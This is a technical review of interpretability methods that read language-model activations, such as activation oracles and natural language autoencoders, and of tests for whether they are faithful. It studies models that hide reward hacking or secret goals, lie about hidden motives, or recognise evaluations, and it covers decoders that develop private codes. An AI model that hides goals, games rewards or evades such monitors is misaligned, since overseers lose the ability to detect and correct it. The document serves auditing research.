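Karvonen and colleagues tried adding feature names to their oracles' training and decided against it. They generated names for features from three layers of Qwen3-8B and kept about 45,000 that passed a quality test, at a cost of roughly $1,000. They turned each name into four yes-or-no questions, about 180,000 in total, such as whether a feature for stadium scenes was related to sports or to libraries. In a separate task, the oracle had to predict the five passages that most strongly activated a feature.

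The oracle became much better at describing features, though no better than the language model that had written the names. It improved modestly on some new classification tasks but very little on the tests for hidden secrets and behaviours, where it sometimes got slightly worse. This may be partly because each training vector held a single feature, whereas an activation from a real conversation combines dozens. That can't be the whole explanation, because Li and colleagues' explainers also learned from single features and still described whole activations better than the nearest-feature method did.

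### Replacing names with measurements

*SAEExplainer* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used Neuronpedia names only to start training. The model being trained then wrote several descriptions of each new feature, another model wrote text from each description, and the researchers measured how strongly the text activated the feature. Further training favoured the descriptions with higher scores. For a feature representing the Dart programming language, text written from the official name, which mentioned web development and coding syntax, didn't activate the feature at all, while text written from the trained model's description activated it strongly.

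On one layer of Gemma-2-9B, the share of generated texts that activated the intended feature rose from 21 per cent with the default names to 46 per cent with the trained model's names. Names by Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 40 per cent. Some of this gain is expected, because training rewarded nearly the same thing. On a separate measure of how well descriptions capture the inputs that activate a feature, the trained model scored 77.3, about the same as GPT-5's 77.0.

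De Schamphelaere and colleagues train a model to write example texts for a direction instead of describing it. They reward the model according to how closely the target's activations on those texts align with the direction. When a language model read eight of these texts for each steering vector, it picked the right concept from ten candidates 95.8 per cent of the time for text concepts and 83.7 per cent for persona behaviours. The target's activations determine whether a text matches the direction, but someone still has to work out what the texts have in common.

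## Training by reconstruction in place of labels

De Schamphelaere and colleagues used the target's own activations to judge whether a text matched a direction. A natural language autoencoder makes a similar comparison for whole activations and plain English descriptions. One language model, the decoder, describes an activation in words, and a second, the reconstructor, tries to rebuild the activation from those words alone. Researchers don't need to know the correct description because they can compare the rebuilt activation with the original. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced the method at Anthropic in May 2026.

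### How the training works

Both models start as copies of the target. The reconstructor keeps only the target's layers up to the one the activation came from, and a learned linear map and offset turn its final vector into a reconstruction. Each training step then goes as follows:

1. The target model reads a passage such as "The ferry was late because of the wind", and the researchers store an activation h from one layer.
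2. The decoder writes several descriptions of h. One might mention a delayed boat and another a cancelled concert.
3. The reconstructor reads each description and produces a vector ĥ.
4. Reinforcement learning makes the decoder more likely to write descriptions like the ones that brought ĥ closest to h.
5. The reconstructor's weights also change, so that the same descriptions would produce vectors closer to h.

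The decoder needs reinforcement learning because it picks its words at random from a set of probabilities, and ordinary training can't pass an error in ĥ back through that choice. The loss for the pair is

L = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues scale the activations to length 1. When ĥ also has length 1, the squared distance equals 2(1 − cos θ), where θ is the angle between the two vectors, so only the activation's direction matters. They report the quality of the match as the fraction of variance explained:

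FVE = 1 − L / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h̄ is the average activation. A reconstructor that always output the average would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. The autoencoders typically reached 0.3 to 0.4 after initial supervised training and 0.6 to 0.8 after reinforcement learning. For one 27B model, raising the score from 0.38 to 0.71 took a day and a half on 16 data-centre GPUs.

In training by reconstruction, unlike training with labels, the decoder's text is judged by how well the activation can be rebuilt from it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that a decoder trained this way may report honestly on a model that would lie if asked, because leaving something out makes the reconstruction worse. But this incentive may be weak for the things an auditor cares about. If a hidden goal accounts for 1 per cent of the variation in the activations, mentioning it can raise the fraction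 of variance explained (FVE) by only about 0.01, and a fully trained autoencoder still leaves 20 to 40 per cent unexplained.

### A reward for guessing the context

Chalnev independently developed a closely related method in *Cycle consistent activation oracles*. It takes activations from the middle layer of Qwen3-8B and describes each one in up to 128 tokens. The descriptions were specific enough to pick out the right activation from a pool of 1,000 in 95.7 per cent of cases, but they were often wrong about the content. When the target model was given a problem about Alice giving apples to Bob, the decoder described Sarah giving away marbles.

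Chalnev also gave the target model multiplication problems with two-digit answers. The decoder never produced the exact answer, but its descriptions had the right first digit in 52 per cent of cases. A linear probe on activations from the same position found the first digit every time, so the decoder missed information that the activation contained.

Chalnev attributes this to the reward, which favours guessing the text around the activation. The reconstructor is a version of the target model, so text that resembles the original prompt tends to put it in a similar state. A decoder could therefore do well just by recovering the prompt's text. It could also recover an arithmetic problem from the activation, solve it, and report an answer the target hadn't reached.

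Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also saw some text inversion, where explanations quoted the passage word for word. They point out that their decoder can't reproduce everything, because an explanation has fewer than 500 tokens and the training passages were longer. They think describing the model's processing may be a better use of the limited space than quotation, but that more training could still push the decoder towards quotation.

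### Where labels come back in

In early experiments that trained with reconstruction alone, some runs ended in garbled text even as the FVE rose. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first trained the decoder to turn activations into summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5, and the reconstructor to turn those summaries back into activations. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* puts the number of text snippets at about 500,000.

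These summaries are labels derived from the surrounding text. Opus was prompted to name the four or five features most useful for predicting what comes next, focusing on what a language model must be "thinking about" where the snippet ends. Opus was given only the snippet, so each summary is a guess about another model's state. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that the prompt is deliberately leading and inevitably introduces unknown biases.

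They tried to limit those biases by using mostly ordinary text instead of conversations, since a news report contains no assistant persona for Opus to speculate about. About 95 per cent of the corpus was ordinary text, and the rest came from conversations with earlier Claude models. The drawback is that the decoder trains on few activations from a model acting as an assistant. For the open-weight models, half of the activations used in reinforcement learning came from conversations.

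A penalty then keeps the decoder close to the style it learned from Opus. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* describes how it works. In simplified form, the decoder maximises

−‖h − ĥ‖² − β · KL

where KL measures how far the decoder's word probabilities have moved from those it had after the supervised start, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Chalnev's version measures the drift from the original language model instead. The penalty discourages descriptions that only the reconstructor could use. It also holds the decoder near Opus's way of describing language models, whether or not that way is accurate. False starting descriptions can survive reconstruction training, as the experiment with Qwen2.5-7B showed.

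Starting as a copy of the target also influences the decoder. None of this is strictly circular, because no label comes from the target's self-reports. But the decoder's words for a model's beliefs or intentions come from Opus and from the target's earlier training, and the reconstruction score doesn't test whether those words apply.

### Explanations that outside evidence supported

Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in another language. In one such case, the explanations referred to Russian well before the model wrote any, and even before the user mentioned vodka. They suggested that the model had taken the user for a native Russian speaker. This led the researchers to search for, and find, training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but not the reply. It is hard to see what question to an activation oracle would have given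 them the same lead.

The researchers also edited explanations to see whether the target's behaviour would change to match. Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the explanation at the line break mentioned a rabbit. They replaced "rabbit" with "mouse" throughout the explanation, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two vectors to the target's activation. The model then often ended the line with "mouse" or "house" instead of "rabbit", but the steering worked only about half the time, and some completions were odd.

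In a similar test, the system prompt said that even numbers would earn a reward, and Opus gave even numbers although the user had asked for an odd one. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation produced a vector that made odd answers more common. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this as evidence that the explanation captured a belief behind the model's choice. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* offers a weaker reading, that the vector carries the content of the edit and the model responds much as it would to a prompt mentioning a penalty. The model's internal state clearly affects the choice, but it could be a belief or, just as easily, a representation of the instructions.

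### How often the explanations are wrong

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 extract the checkable claims from explanations of Opus 4.6's activations and compare them with the source passage. Claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about details. Most false claims were still related to the passage. For example, for a passage about Korean historical records, an explanation named a chronicle that the passage never mentioned. The rate of false claims was substantial and stayed roughly flat as the reconstructions improved.

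Dingeto (2026) reports in *Train the Model, Not the Reader* that 74.7 per cent of the claims in randomly chosen explanations were false. Generating five explanations and having a separate judge choose the most accurate one lowered this share only to 68.8 per cent.

A claim is more likely to be true if it recurs in the explanations of several neighbouring tokens, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use this as a rough guide. This probably works best for catching details that the decoder invents at random, because a mistaken idea from the initial supervised training or from the decoder's own weights could recur at every token.

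All these checks concern claims about the passage. The error rate for claims about the model's reasoning is unknown. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* recommends publishing the error rate for checkable claims and treating it as a lower bound for the others, though it concedes that the two may not be alike.

### The hidden-motive audit

The most striking result comes from the version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that exploits flaws in reward models and hides this. It puts chocolate in recipes and asks for tips, among other habits. An auditing agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to find the motive behind these habits. Listing them wasn't enough, and the agent succeeded only if its report showed that the model knew of the reward-model flaws as a documented phenomenon.

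According to Anthropic, agents without access to the model's training data succeeded in 12 to 15 per cent of attempts with the autoencoder and in less than 3 per cent without it, even when they had other interpretability tools. In a typical success, the agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe and then found explanations describing this as a known bias of reward models. The autoencoder helped agents connect a habit to the motive but did not significantly increase the number of habits they found.

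The autoencoder's training corpus contained none of the invented documents about the flaws. But the researchers' caveat about the Oxford study also applies here. The decoder's starting weights already contained that information, so the motive may not have come from the activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues interpret the result as training that draws out information already in the model. An auditor may not mind where the information came from, since the answer was right. If it came from the weights, though, the explanation is closer to the output of an introspection adapter than to a reading of the activation. Giving the same decoder activations from an ordinary Haiku 3.5 would help to identify the source, as a similar swap did for PersonaQA.

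### Autoencoders that never held the secret

In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) applied the published autoencoders for four open-weight models to fine-tuned versions of those models that each hide a secret word. They did not retrain the autoencoders, so the decoders could not have learned the secret words in training. For each neutral prompt, they subtracted the original model's activation from the fine-tuned model's, as Minder and colleagues had done, and had the decoder describe the difference.

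The descriptions named the secret word for most of the fine-tuned models. The decoder also mentioned each word much more often for the model that hid it than for the others, except for "book" and, to a lesser extent, "song", which it mentioned for nearly every model. The clearest signals came from tokens before the user's message, so an auditor could sometimes find the word without a special prompt and before the model had written anything.

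A decoder trained on whole activations might have failed to describe differences between them. To test this, the researchers combined the activations of single words, as in "king" minus "man" plus "woman", and checked whether the description contained the expected fourth word. At the word's own position, the description contained it in 80 to 87 per cent of cases and almost never included the subtracted word.

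An autoencoder trained on one model cannot always be reused on fine-tuned versions of it. Reconstruction remained good for lightly fine-tuned Qwen and Gemma models, but for the 70B Llama models the fraction of variance explained (FVE) fell by 0.24 to 0.39 on prompts about the secret word. The original autoencoder was unusable for a version of Qwen that had been trained extensively on more code.

The autoencoders did less well on models trained to give harmful advice. An agent that read their descriptions averaged 2.67 out of 5 at identifying what the training had done, compared with 3.18 for an activation oracle, 3.55 for the method of Minder and colleagues, and 1.80 for an agent that could only chat with the models. The descriptions usually began with a genre and format, such as a blog-style article, and mentioned the subject of the advice only in passing. The agent then mistook the repeated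 format labels for the main finding. Opus had been told to describe features of genre and style when it wrote the original summaries, so the initial supervised training may have caused some of this.

Blasi Núñez and colleagues also trained two autoencoders further, adding a bonus to the reconstruction reward whenever a description contained the right word. On words held back from training, the rate of correct mentions rose from 9.2 to 35.8 per cent for Qwen and from 5.9 to 10.0 per cent for Gemma. Qwen's gain is impressive given that the training used only six secret words, mixed with word analogies. But the bonus is a planted label, which the experimenters could give only because they knew the secrets.

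### A starting point for answering questions

An autoencoder's decoder determines what its output mentions, so an investigator can't ask it specific questions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried training such decoders for Opus 4.6 to answer questions, using LatentQA. For comparison, they replaced the autoencoder training with text prediction on the tokens before an activation, which takes less compute, and followed it with the same LatentQA training.

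Starting from an autoencoder worked better than starting from Opus without any practice on activations, but text prediction was often as good and needed less computation. Further reinforcement learning did not steadily improve the results, and a decoder that had learned only from Opus's summaries sometimes beat one that had gone on to reconstruction training. After two or three million examples of text prediction, the decoders ignored one set of questions and tried to reproduce the preceding text.

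These comparisons are rough because simple changes to a question's wording moved the scores by about 10 per cent. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that an autoencoder is not currently the most practical starting point for a strong activation oracle.

### Identifying an activation without describing it

Two papers from October 2026 explain why a good reconstruction can come with a false description. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* separates the part of a description that picks out an activation from the part that says what the activation does. Suppose a description says that an activation responds to words like "sorry" and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The mention of "sorry" may be enough for the reconstructor to rebuild the activation. Replacing the claim about bad news with a claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class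 would change the score only to the extent that the new words changed the rebuilt vector.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' own tests fit this account. Deleting a single true claim from an explanation harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one. But deleting a false claim on the right topic did more harm than deleting an unrelated one, so a false statement can increase the reward by being close to the subject. Both trends were noisy, and the tests covered only claims about the passage.

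In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, Denamganaï (2026) tested how well a published autoencoder's reconstructor could be used to identify the right description of an activation. The reconstructor rebuilt the activation from each candidate description, and each result was compared with the real activation. This method picked the right description in all 320 comparisons when the rival descriptions came from other conversations. When the rival was the same description with one claim made false, the method picked the right one only 60.2 per cent of the time. With 35 comparisons and a standard error of 6.7 points, that is hard to distinguish from the 50 per cent expected by chance.

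A human reader would probably do worse, since no person can compare a description with the activation itself. The false claims were also easy ones that could be checked against the conversation. However, Denamganaï treated the autoencoder's explanations as the true descriptions, and such explanations often contain false claims. The experiment therefore shows that adding one false claim barely changes the score, but it can't show how a fully accurate description would score.

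Denamganaï proposes adding comparisons of this kind to the training. A typical loss for them is

max(0, γ − s_true + s_false)

where s is the score of each description and γ is the margin by which the true one should win. Somebody would have to say which description was true, so this would bring labels back, and for claims about a model's intentions nobody has them.

### Claims that the reconstruction ignores

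Dingeto examined 1,517 specific claims in explanations from a published autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B. A language model changed one claim at a time to a false alternative and left everything else alone. Dingeto then measured

Δ = r(z) − r(z′)

where z is the original explanation, z′ is the altered one, and r is the similarity between the rebuilt and the real activation, adjusted so that a mismatched pair scores 0 and a perfect match scores 1. If Δ is close to zero, the reconstruction did not depend on the claim.

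The explanations scored 0.84 on average, but with a threshold of 0.05 only 2.1 per cent of the claims made a difference. A lower threshold gave 4.2 per cent, and a higher one gave 1.6 per cent. These figures are lower bounds, because the test is not very sensitive. In a control where the activation was known to encode a topic, the test detected that topic only 28 per cent of the time.

Other changes to the explanations suggest that their general meaning carries the score:

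| Change to the explanation | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.84 |
| Paraphrase | 0.75 |
| Shuffle the words | 0.32 |
| Remove the content words | 0.04 |

Many of the details may be missing from the activation, since probes were only about a third as accurate on specific facts as on the general topic. If they are missing, an accurate decoder would have to leave them out, but the reconstruction objective hardly penalises it for inventing them.

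### Private codes

Dingeto found a different failure, in which the reconstructor learned to use the decoder's false words as signals. The study used small models trained from scratch on stories with a fixed pattern, where the true content of every activation is known. In one story, Mia is in a forest with a compass. The decoder wrote that she was at the market with a mirror, and the explanation still scored 0.94. Changing "market" or "mirror" to another word lowered the score by about 0.1, whereas changing the correct name "Mia" lowered it by only 0.01.

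Codes like this appeared in all five runs with standard training, even though training began with correct descriptions. When Dingeto replaced the reconstructor with one that had never seen the decoder's output, the new one mostly did not depend on the coded words but still used the true claims. The Alignment Research Center had warned of this failure when it judged similar proposals in its contest.

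The evidence from larger autoencoders is more encouraging. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased explanations, shuffled their paragraphs and translated them into French, and the FVE fell only slightly. Denamganaï had an uninvolved model rewrite the explanations, and the reconstruction worsened by 2.1 per cent of the gap between the original explanation and a description of a different activation. These tests would expose a code that depended on exact wording, but they could miss one that depended on content, because a paraphrase of "Mia was at the market" still mentions the market. Dingeto's audit of the Qwen autoencoder partly covers that gap. It found that 98 per cent of claims had no detectable effect on the reconstruction, and a claim that makes no difference to the reconstruction can't be carrying a code. The likelier problem with those claims is that they are invented.

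### Training the target to stay readable

Dingeto first tried two more obvious remedies. Rewarding the decoder for claims that affected the reconstruction led it to rearrange its sentences, but no more of its claims affected the reconstruction than before. Training the target model to bring its activations closer to their reconstructions removed information that probes could previously read.

The remedy that worked, called RECAP, also changes the target model but gives it an outside standard. During the target's training, small linear classifiers read a middle layer and predict chosen facts, such as which words have appeared recently. The target minimises

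L = L_text + w · L_content

where L_text is the ordinary loss for predicting text, L_content is the classifiers' loss, and w sets how much the classifiers count. This pushes the target to keep the chosen facts in a form that a simple probe can read.

In the story models, new autoencoders trained on the altered targets stated the chosen facts correctly almost every time, and no private codes appeared. The results were weaker for Pythia-160M, a small language model trained on real text. Of the words the decoder claimed were present, 44 to 46 per cent actually were, compared with 6 per cent for a control model. Probes read the same activations much better than the decoder did, ranking its true claims above its false ones with an AUROC of 0.965, up from 0.823 without RECAP.

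Keeping 64 chosen words readable raised Pythia's text-prediction loss by 0.010, which is too small to distinguish from no change. Keeping 512 words readable raised it by 0.14 to 0.20, which makes the model 15 to 22 per cent more uncertain about each next token. Maintaining the benefit also requires applying the classifiers during further training. When Dingeto continued training the model without them, most of the benefit disappeared within 250 steps, but applying them at every tenth step preserved much of it.

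RECAP can't help with a finished model unless the developer trains the model further, and it did not make words outside the chosen list easier to read. It also shows only that the model stores a fact, which may not affect the model's behaviour. The larger obstacle for auditing is that the classifiers need correct answers. A developer can compute which words appeared in a passage, but has no such answers for a goal the model acquired without anyone noticing.

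### Rewarding accurate text

*Faithful Activation Verbalization*, from September 2026, changes the reward instead. Its preference training gives each rebuilt passage a score:

R = 0.35G + 0.35D + 0.30A

G measures whether another model can use the rebuilt passage to answer a question about its overall meaning, and D does the same for a question about a detail. A measures how well the names and numbers match, so it penalises a wrong name directly, unlike a reconstruction score. Imitating the highest-scoring passages without contrasting them with worse ones gave almost none of the benefit.

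In a test with Qwen3-4B, one round of this training raised the score for overall meaning from 0.254 to 0.334 and the score for details from 0.335 to 0.403. The score for matching names and numbers barely changed, going from 0.232 to 0.228. Further rounds improved the answers but also made the rebuilt passages longer and more repetitive.

The method's low rate of invented patient names doesn't seem to come from the new reward either, since the rate was 6 per cent before the preference training and 10 per cent after it. The more likely cause is that the decoder wasn't answering a question, so nothing prompted it to supply a name. Natural language autoencoders, which the paper did not test, also describe activations without a question but still invent details, which suggests that removing the question isn't enough by itself to prevent invention.

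## How to check what a trained decoder is reading

A decoder can do well on its own test set by recovering the prompt, repeating the target model's account of itself or drawing on its own knowledge. Four tests expose these strategies. Two of them only remove inputs. They come first because they take little work and can show that a set of questions is useless before anyone trains a model to keep a secret.

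### Four tests in order

*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* applied the text-only test to fact extraction. The test gives an ordinary copy of the target model the text instead of the activations. If the copy does as well as the decoder, the questions can't rule out text inversion. The copy should get everything the target had read up to the point where the activations were taken, because attention can carry information from early words into later activations. Ideally, the copy should also be trained on the same labels, because otherwise some of the decoder's advantage may come from practice with the questions.

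In the question-only test, the developer gives the trained decoder the question without the text or the activations. Any score above chance then comes from the decoder's own knowledge or from questions that reveal their answers. An ordinary copy of the target model can't replace the decoder in this test, because it hasn't learned which answers were common in the decoder's training.

The swap test keeps the nearby words the same and changes what the target read earlier. Suppose a user has missed the last ferry in one conversation and arrived early in another, and both conversations end with "So what should I do now?" The developer records activations over that question only and asks the decoder whether the user missed the ferry. A decoder that recovers only the nearby words must give the same answer both times. AObench, the benchmark released with *Building Better Activation Oracles*, includes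 a similar test that checks whether the two answers differ meaningfully. A decoder could pass by guessing, so a developer should also check each answer against its own conversation. Passing doesn't completely rule out text inversion, since the decoder may have recovered the earlier sentence about the ferry.

The disagreement test uses held-out cases in which the experimenter knows the truth and the target's self-description contradicts it. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) tested probes with a clean version of this. Two models deny having the same hidden goal, but only one has it, so the same denial is a lie from one model and honest from the other. The researchers removed the models' reasoning so that the transcripts had the same structure. Their best probe separated the two sets of activations with an AUROC of 0.995, catching 94 per cent of the lies and flagging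 3 per cent of the honest denials. They had trained it mainly on statements that contradicted something earlier in a conversation, so it is unlikely to have just learned to tell these two models apart. A decoder that failed on the same activations would be missing information they contain.

The honest denials are essential, because they penalise a decoder that simply treats every denial as a lie.

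The experimenter also needs grounds for believing that a statement is a lie. Hollinsworth and colleagues accept any of three:

- The conversation contains clear evidence of the truth, such as the result of a tool the model used.
- The model states the truth once a minimal edit removes its incentive to deny it.
- The model has learned training data that it could learn only by taking the fact to be true, which covers planted facts.

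### A worked table

Suppose a developer has two decoders and 200 questions such as "Is the model secretly trying to sell boats?" The correct answer to half of them is yes. The figures below are invented.

| Test (invented figures) | Decoder A | Decoder B |
|---|---|---|
| Original test, with activations | 88% | 88% |
| Text-only copy of the target | 74% | 74% |
| Question only | 52% | 71% |
| Swap test, both answers in a pair correct | 66% | 8% |
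| Disagreement test | 79% | 51% |

The original test can't tell the two decoders apart. The text-only score is the same in both columns because it is computed without either decoder. The 14-point gap between that score and the decoders' score might come from the activations.

The question-only score casts doubt on that explanation for decoder B, which gets 71 per cent with no information about the target. It has probably learned that experimenters plant a wish to sell boats more often than a wish to melt the moon. Decoder A scores close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

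In the swap test, random guessing would get both answers right 25 per cent of the time, and a decoder that always gave both prompts the same answer would score zero. Decoder B's 8 per cent suggests it relies mostly on the question and the nearby words. Decoder A uses something from earlier in the conversation, though that could still be the text itself.

The disagreement test has 100 lying denials and 100 honest ones. Decoder B's 51 per cent could come from guessing or from repeating every denial, so the developer has to look at the two groups separately. If B answers "no hidden goal" for 95 of the lies and 97 of the honest denials, it is repeating what the models claim. Decoder A catches 64 of the lies and wrongly flags 6 honest denials, so it has information that isn't in the denials. But it misses over a third of the lies, so a "no" from it is weak evidence that a model has no hidden goal.

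### How the released oracles did

Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026), in *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, ran tests like these on the released oracles for Qwen3 models. Their missing-information experiment is a swap test. They wrote 25 pairs of puzzles, each with a complete version and one that left out a fact, such as the length and width of a swimming pool. From the target's reasoning they chose 54 neutral phrases, such as "No, because it's a". They then inserted the same phrases into its reasoning about the incomplete puzzles and asked the oracle whether the model was missing information:

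| Puzzle | Words at the recorded positions | Oracle reports missing information |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | The target's own | 59% |
| Incomplete | The target's own | 78% |
| Incomplete | Copied from the complete puzzle's reasoning | 57% |

When the words were the same, the oracle gave the same answer in 53 of 54 cases, whether or not the puzzle was complete. It identified the missing fact at most once. The higher figure of 78 per cent is consistent with text inversion, since the target's reasoning about an incomplete puzzle is visibly confused. However, the researchers report no probe on these activations, so the activations for a phrase like "No, because it's a" may not encode the missing fact.

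The oracle did somewhat better at explaining why a model was about to backtrack. The researchers collected 2,300 places where Qwen3-32B backtracked and the preceding text didn't make the reason obvious. About 230 of the oracle's answers were correct and specific. Removing the cases that a language model could answer from the preceding text left about 100. In a separate comparison, a language model that saw only the words at the recorded positions got none of 181 cases right, and it got 51 right when it also saw the user's prompt.

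They then edited the reasoning in cases the oracle had got right, so that the model would backtrack for a different reason, and kept the words at the recorded positions unchanged. In one case, the target had checked 17 × 23 with an algebraic identity, and the edited version checked only the last digit. The oracle's answer changed from algebraic identities to doubts about digits other than the last. Across 15 edited cases:

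- Eight answers changed correctly.
- Five answers did not change.
- Two answers changed to a wrong reason.

All eight correct answers restated a keyword, such as "units digit", from just before the recorded positions. The activations clearly affected these answers, but the oracle may only have recovered words that attention had carried forward. A stricter edit would change the mistake several sentences before the recorded positions and keep everything after it the same.

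The work on censored topics shows why the question-only test is necessary. Some Qwen3 models have learned facts about politically sensitive subjects in China but give false answers about them, and the researchers hoped an oracle could extract these facts from the activations. But the oracles started as copies of Qwen3, so they had already learned the same facts. An oracle's answers were comparable or better when it received no activations. The researchers suspect that training it to answer questions had partly undone the model's censorship. Its answers could therefore be true without coming from the target's activations.

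The study also found that an oracle detected a weak "pirate" steering vector before the generated text showed any change, while a language model reading the text did not detect it. In another test, an oracle chose the right description of a change in reasoning from four options 66 per cent of the time, compared with 47 per cent for a model given only the words at the same positions. The test had 15 questions, so the difference was three answers.

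Another problem was vagueness. A judge classified 49.4 per cent of 77 answers as generic, and an answer such as "The model is uncertain about its calculations" fits almost any maths problem. Denamganaï proposes a measure of informativeness that would expose these answers:

I(c) = −log μ(c)

where μ(c) is the share of activations for which the statement c is true. A statement that is true of every activation scores 0, and one that is true of 1 in 100 scores about 4.6. A developer can approximate this by checking how often an answer would also be correct for other conversations.

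### The reply from AObench

*Building Better Activation Oracles* attributes some of the poor results to scoring. Because Qwen oracles tend to answer "no", the original oracle had an accuracy of 0.50 on one sycophancy test but an AUROC of 0.83. For example, an oracle that gives "yes" a probability of 0.3 for a sycophantic reply and 0.1 for an ordinary one answers "no" to both, even though it ranks them correctly.

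This is a good reason to report AUROC, but it doesn't fully explain the earlier results. Jakkli and colleagues also used AUROC for their sycophancy test, and the oracle scored only about 0.60 even with activations from the assistant's whole turn. Their set had ten prompts with a hint about the user's preference and ten without. If each prompt supplied one transcript, that score has a standard error of roughly 0.13, so noise may account for part of the gap. Even with a high AUROC, an investigator still needs labelled examples to choose a threshold for flagging a single transcript.

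Besides the swap test, AObench has ten other tasks, including finding a secret word, predicting the answer a model would give if someone interrupted its reasoning, and naming the domain of a problem. By default, the oracle gets activations from at least 20 tokens, since results from a single token can be misleadingly weak. The researchers tried to make the tasks resistant to text inversion, but a developer should still check each task's score, because the average can rise even if the swap test score doesn't. The researchers also recommend reading a new oracle's outputs by hand.

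### Repeating and rewording the question

A developer can reduce confabulation by asking the decoder the same question several times and keeping an answer only when most of the responses agree. On the secret-word task, *Building Better Activation Oracles* reports 46.6 per cent accuracy without this filter. When at least 80 per cent of ten responses had to agree, accuracy rose to 94.3 per cent, but only 19.4 per cent of cases passed the filter. It therefore produced a correct answer in only about 18 per cent of all cases. That may suit an investigator who wants reliable leads, but a discarded case doesn't show that the model is hiding nothing.

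Agreement also can't reveal mistakes the decoder makes consistently. The oracle with a blind spot for "leaf" gave its first choice, usually a wrong word, an average probability of 0.86. An answer with that probability would pass this filter about 85 per cent of the time.

Rewording the question helps to find answers that depend more on the question than on the activations. In experiments by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, replacing "Why did the assistant answer with this?" with a question about ethical concern could shift scores by about 10 per cent. A leading question also gives the decoder material for inventing a plausible answer. The two-step method in *Faithful Activation Verbalization* avoids this because its decoder does not receive the question. A developer who keeps questions in the prompt should use several wordings, including some that suggest the wrong answer.

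### Confidence and calibration

An investigator may also want to know how far to trust one particular answer. Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, compared five ways of measuring an oracle's confidence. A calibrated oracle is right in 80 per cent of the cases where its confidence is 80 per cent. To measure departures from this, they sorted answers into ten bins by confidence and calculated

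ECE = Σ (n_b / N) · |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

where n_b is the number of answers in bin b and N is the total. Lower is better. They tested four oracles on 20 secret words, with 6,000 cases for each method and oracle. Without activations the input is the same for every word, so no method could be right more than 5 per cent of the time.

| | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3.6-27B | Gemma-2-9B | Gemma-3-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
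| Accuracy, free text | 41% | 23% | 22% | 43% |
| Accuracy, choosing from the 20 words | 65% | 53% | 59% | 55% |
| AUROC, confidence the oracle writes as a number | 0.52 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| AUROC, agreement over 20 answers | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.89 |
| AUROC, choosing from the 20 words | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.96 |

AUROC here is the chance that a correct answer gets higher confidence than a wrong one. A decoder's written confidence is another unreliable self-report. The numbers were useless for telling correct answers from wrong ones, and for Qwen3.6-27B they were higher on average when the answer was wrong.

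Accuracy rose when the researchers scored each of the 20 words directly, because almost every wrong free-text answer had named none of them. The oracle often wrote "secret" or "password" instead. In those cases, direct scoring found the right word 32 to 48 per cent of the time, so a useless free-text answer is poor evidence that the activations lack the information. Low accuracy at one layer can mislead in the same way. With Qwen3.6-27B, accuracy was 6 per cent halfway through the target model and 41 per cent three-quarters of the way through.

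When an auditor is looking for an unknown goal and has no list of candidates, agreement over repeated answers is the most reliable of the five methods. Its expected calibration error (ECE) ranged from 0.057 to 0.177 at the default randomness setting, and five labelled secret words were enough to tune that setting. But corrections fitted to known secrets don't fully carry over to new ones. For Qwen3-8B, one standard correction to the oracle's answer probabilities gave an ECE of 0.018 on further examples of the same words and 0.128 on other words. A hidden goal differs from a secret word far more than secret words differ from each other, so confidence calibrated on secret words could be badly wrong in a real audit.

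### When nobody knows the truth

If nobody planted a belief, a developer can change something that should make the belief stronger or weaker and see whether the readings move with it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used this approach to study evaluation awareness, meaning that a model recognises that it is being tested. They ran their autoencoder on 50 random tokens from each of Claude Opus 4.6's transcripts, and counted a transcript as aware if a grader found awareness in any of the 50 explanations. They tried three manipulations:

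- Test or real use: more than 5 per cent of transcripts counted as aware in 10 of 16 evaluations, and in seven of those the model never wrote that it suspected a test. Among internal coding conversations the figure was 2 in 50, and both of those were about designing evaluations.
- Steering: adding a direction associated with being tested raised the rate in all six evaluations they tried, and subtracting it lowered the rate.
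- Realism: rewriting prompts to look more like real requests lowered the rate or left it the same in all 11 evaluations, though several of the differences were within the noise.

Together, these results make a reasonable case that the readings track something related to the belief, since they would be surprising if references to testing appeared in the explanations at random. But each manipulation also changes something besides the belief. Test prompts are worded differently from real requests, and rewritten prompts differently from the originals, so a decoder could be responding to the wording. Steering adds a vector to the activations the decoder reads, so the decoder may be detecting that vector.

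They don't show how strong the belief is, because nobody has an independent measure of it. The rate also depends on how many tokens the researchers examine. If each explanation has an independent probability q of mentioning a test, the chance of counting a transcript as aware is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

for n tokens. With q at 0.1 per cent, this gives about 5 per cent for 50 tokens and 18 per cent for 200, although the model's belief hasn't changed. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also found a clear undercount. In an evaluation that gives the model an opportunity for blackmail, the autoencoder found awareness less often than the model expressed it in writing, apparently because the 50 tokens usually missed the relevant passage. They recommend using the rates only to compare evaluations or conditions. A rate of 20 per cent doesn't mean that the model thinks there is a 20 per cent chance of a test.

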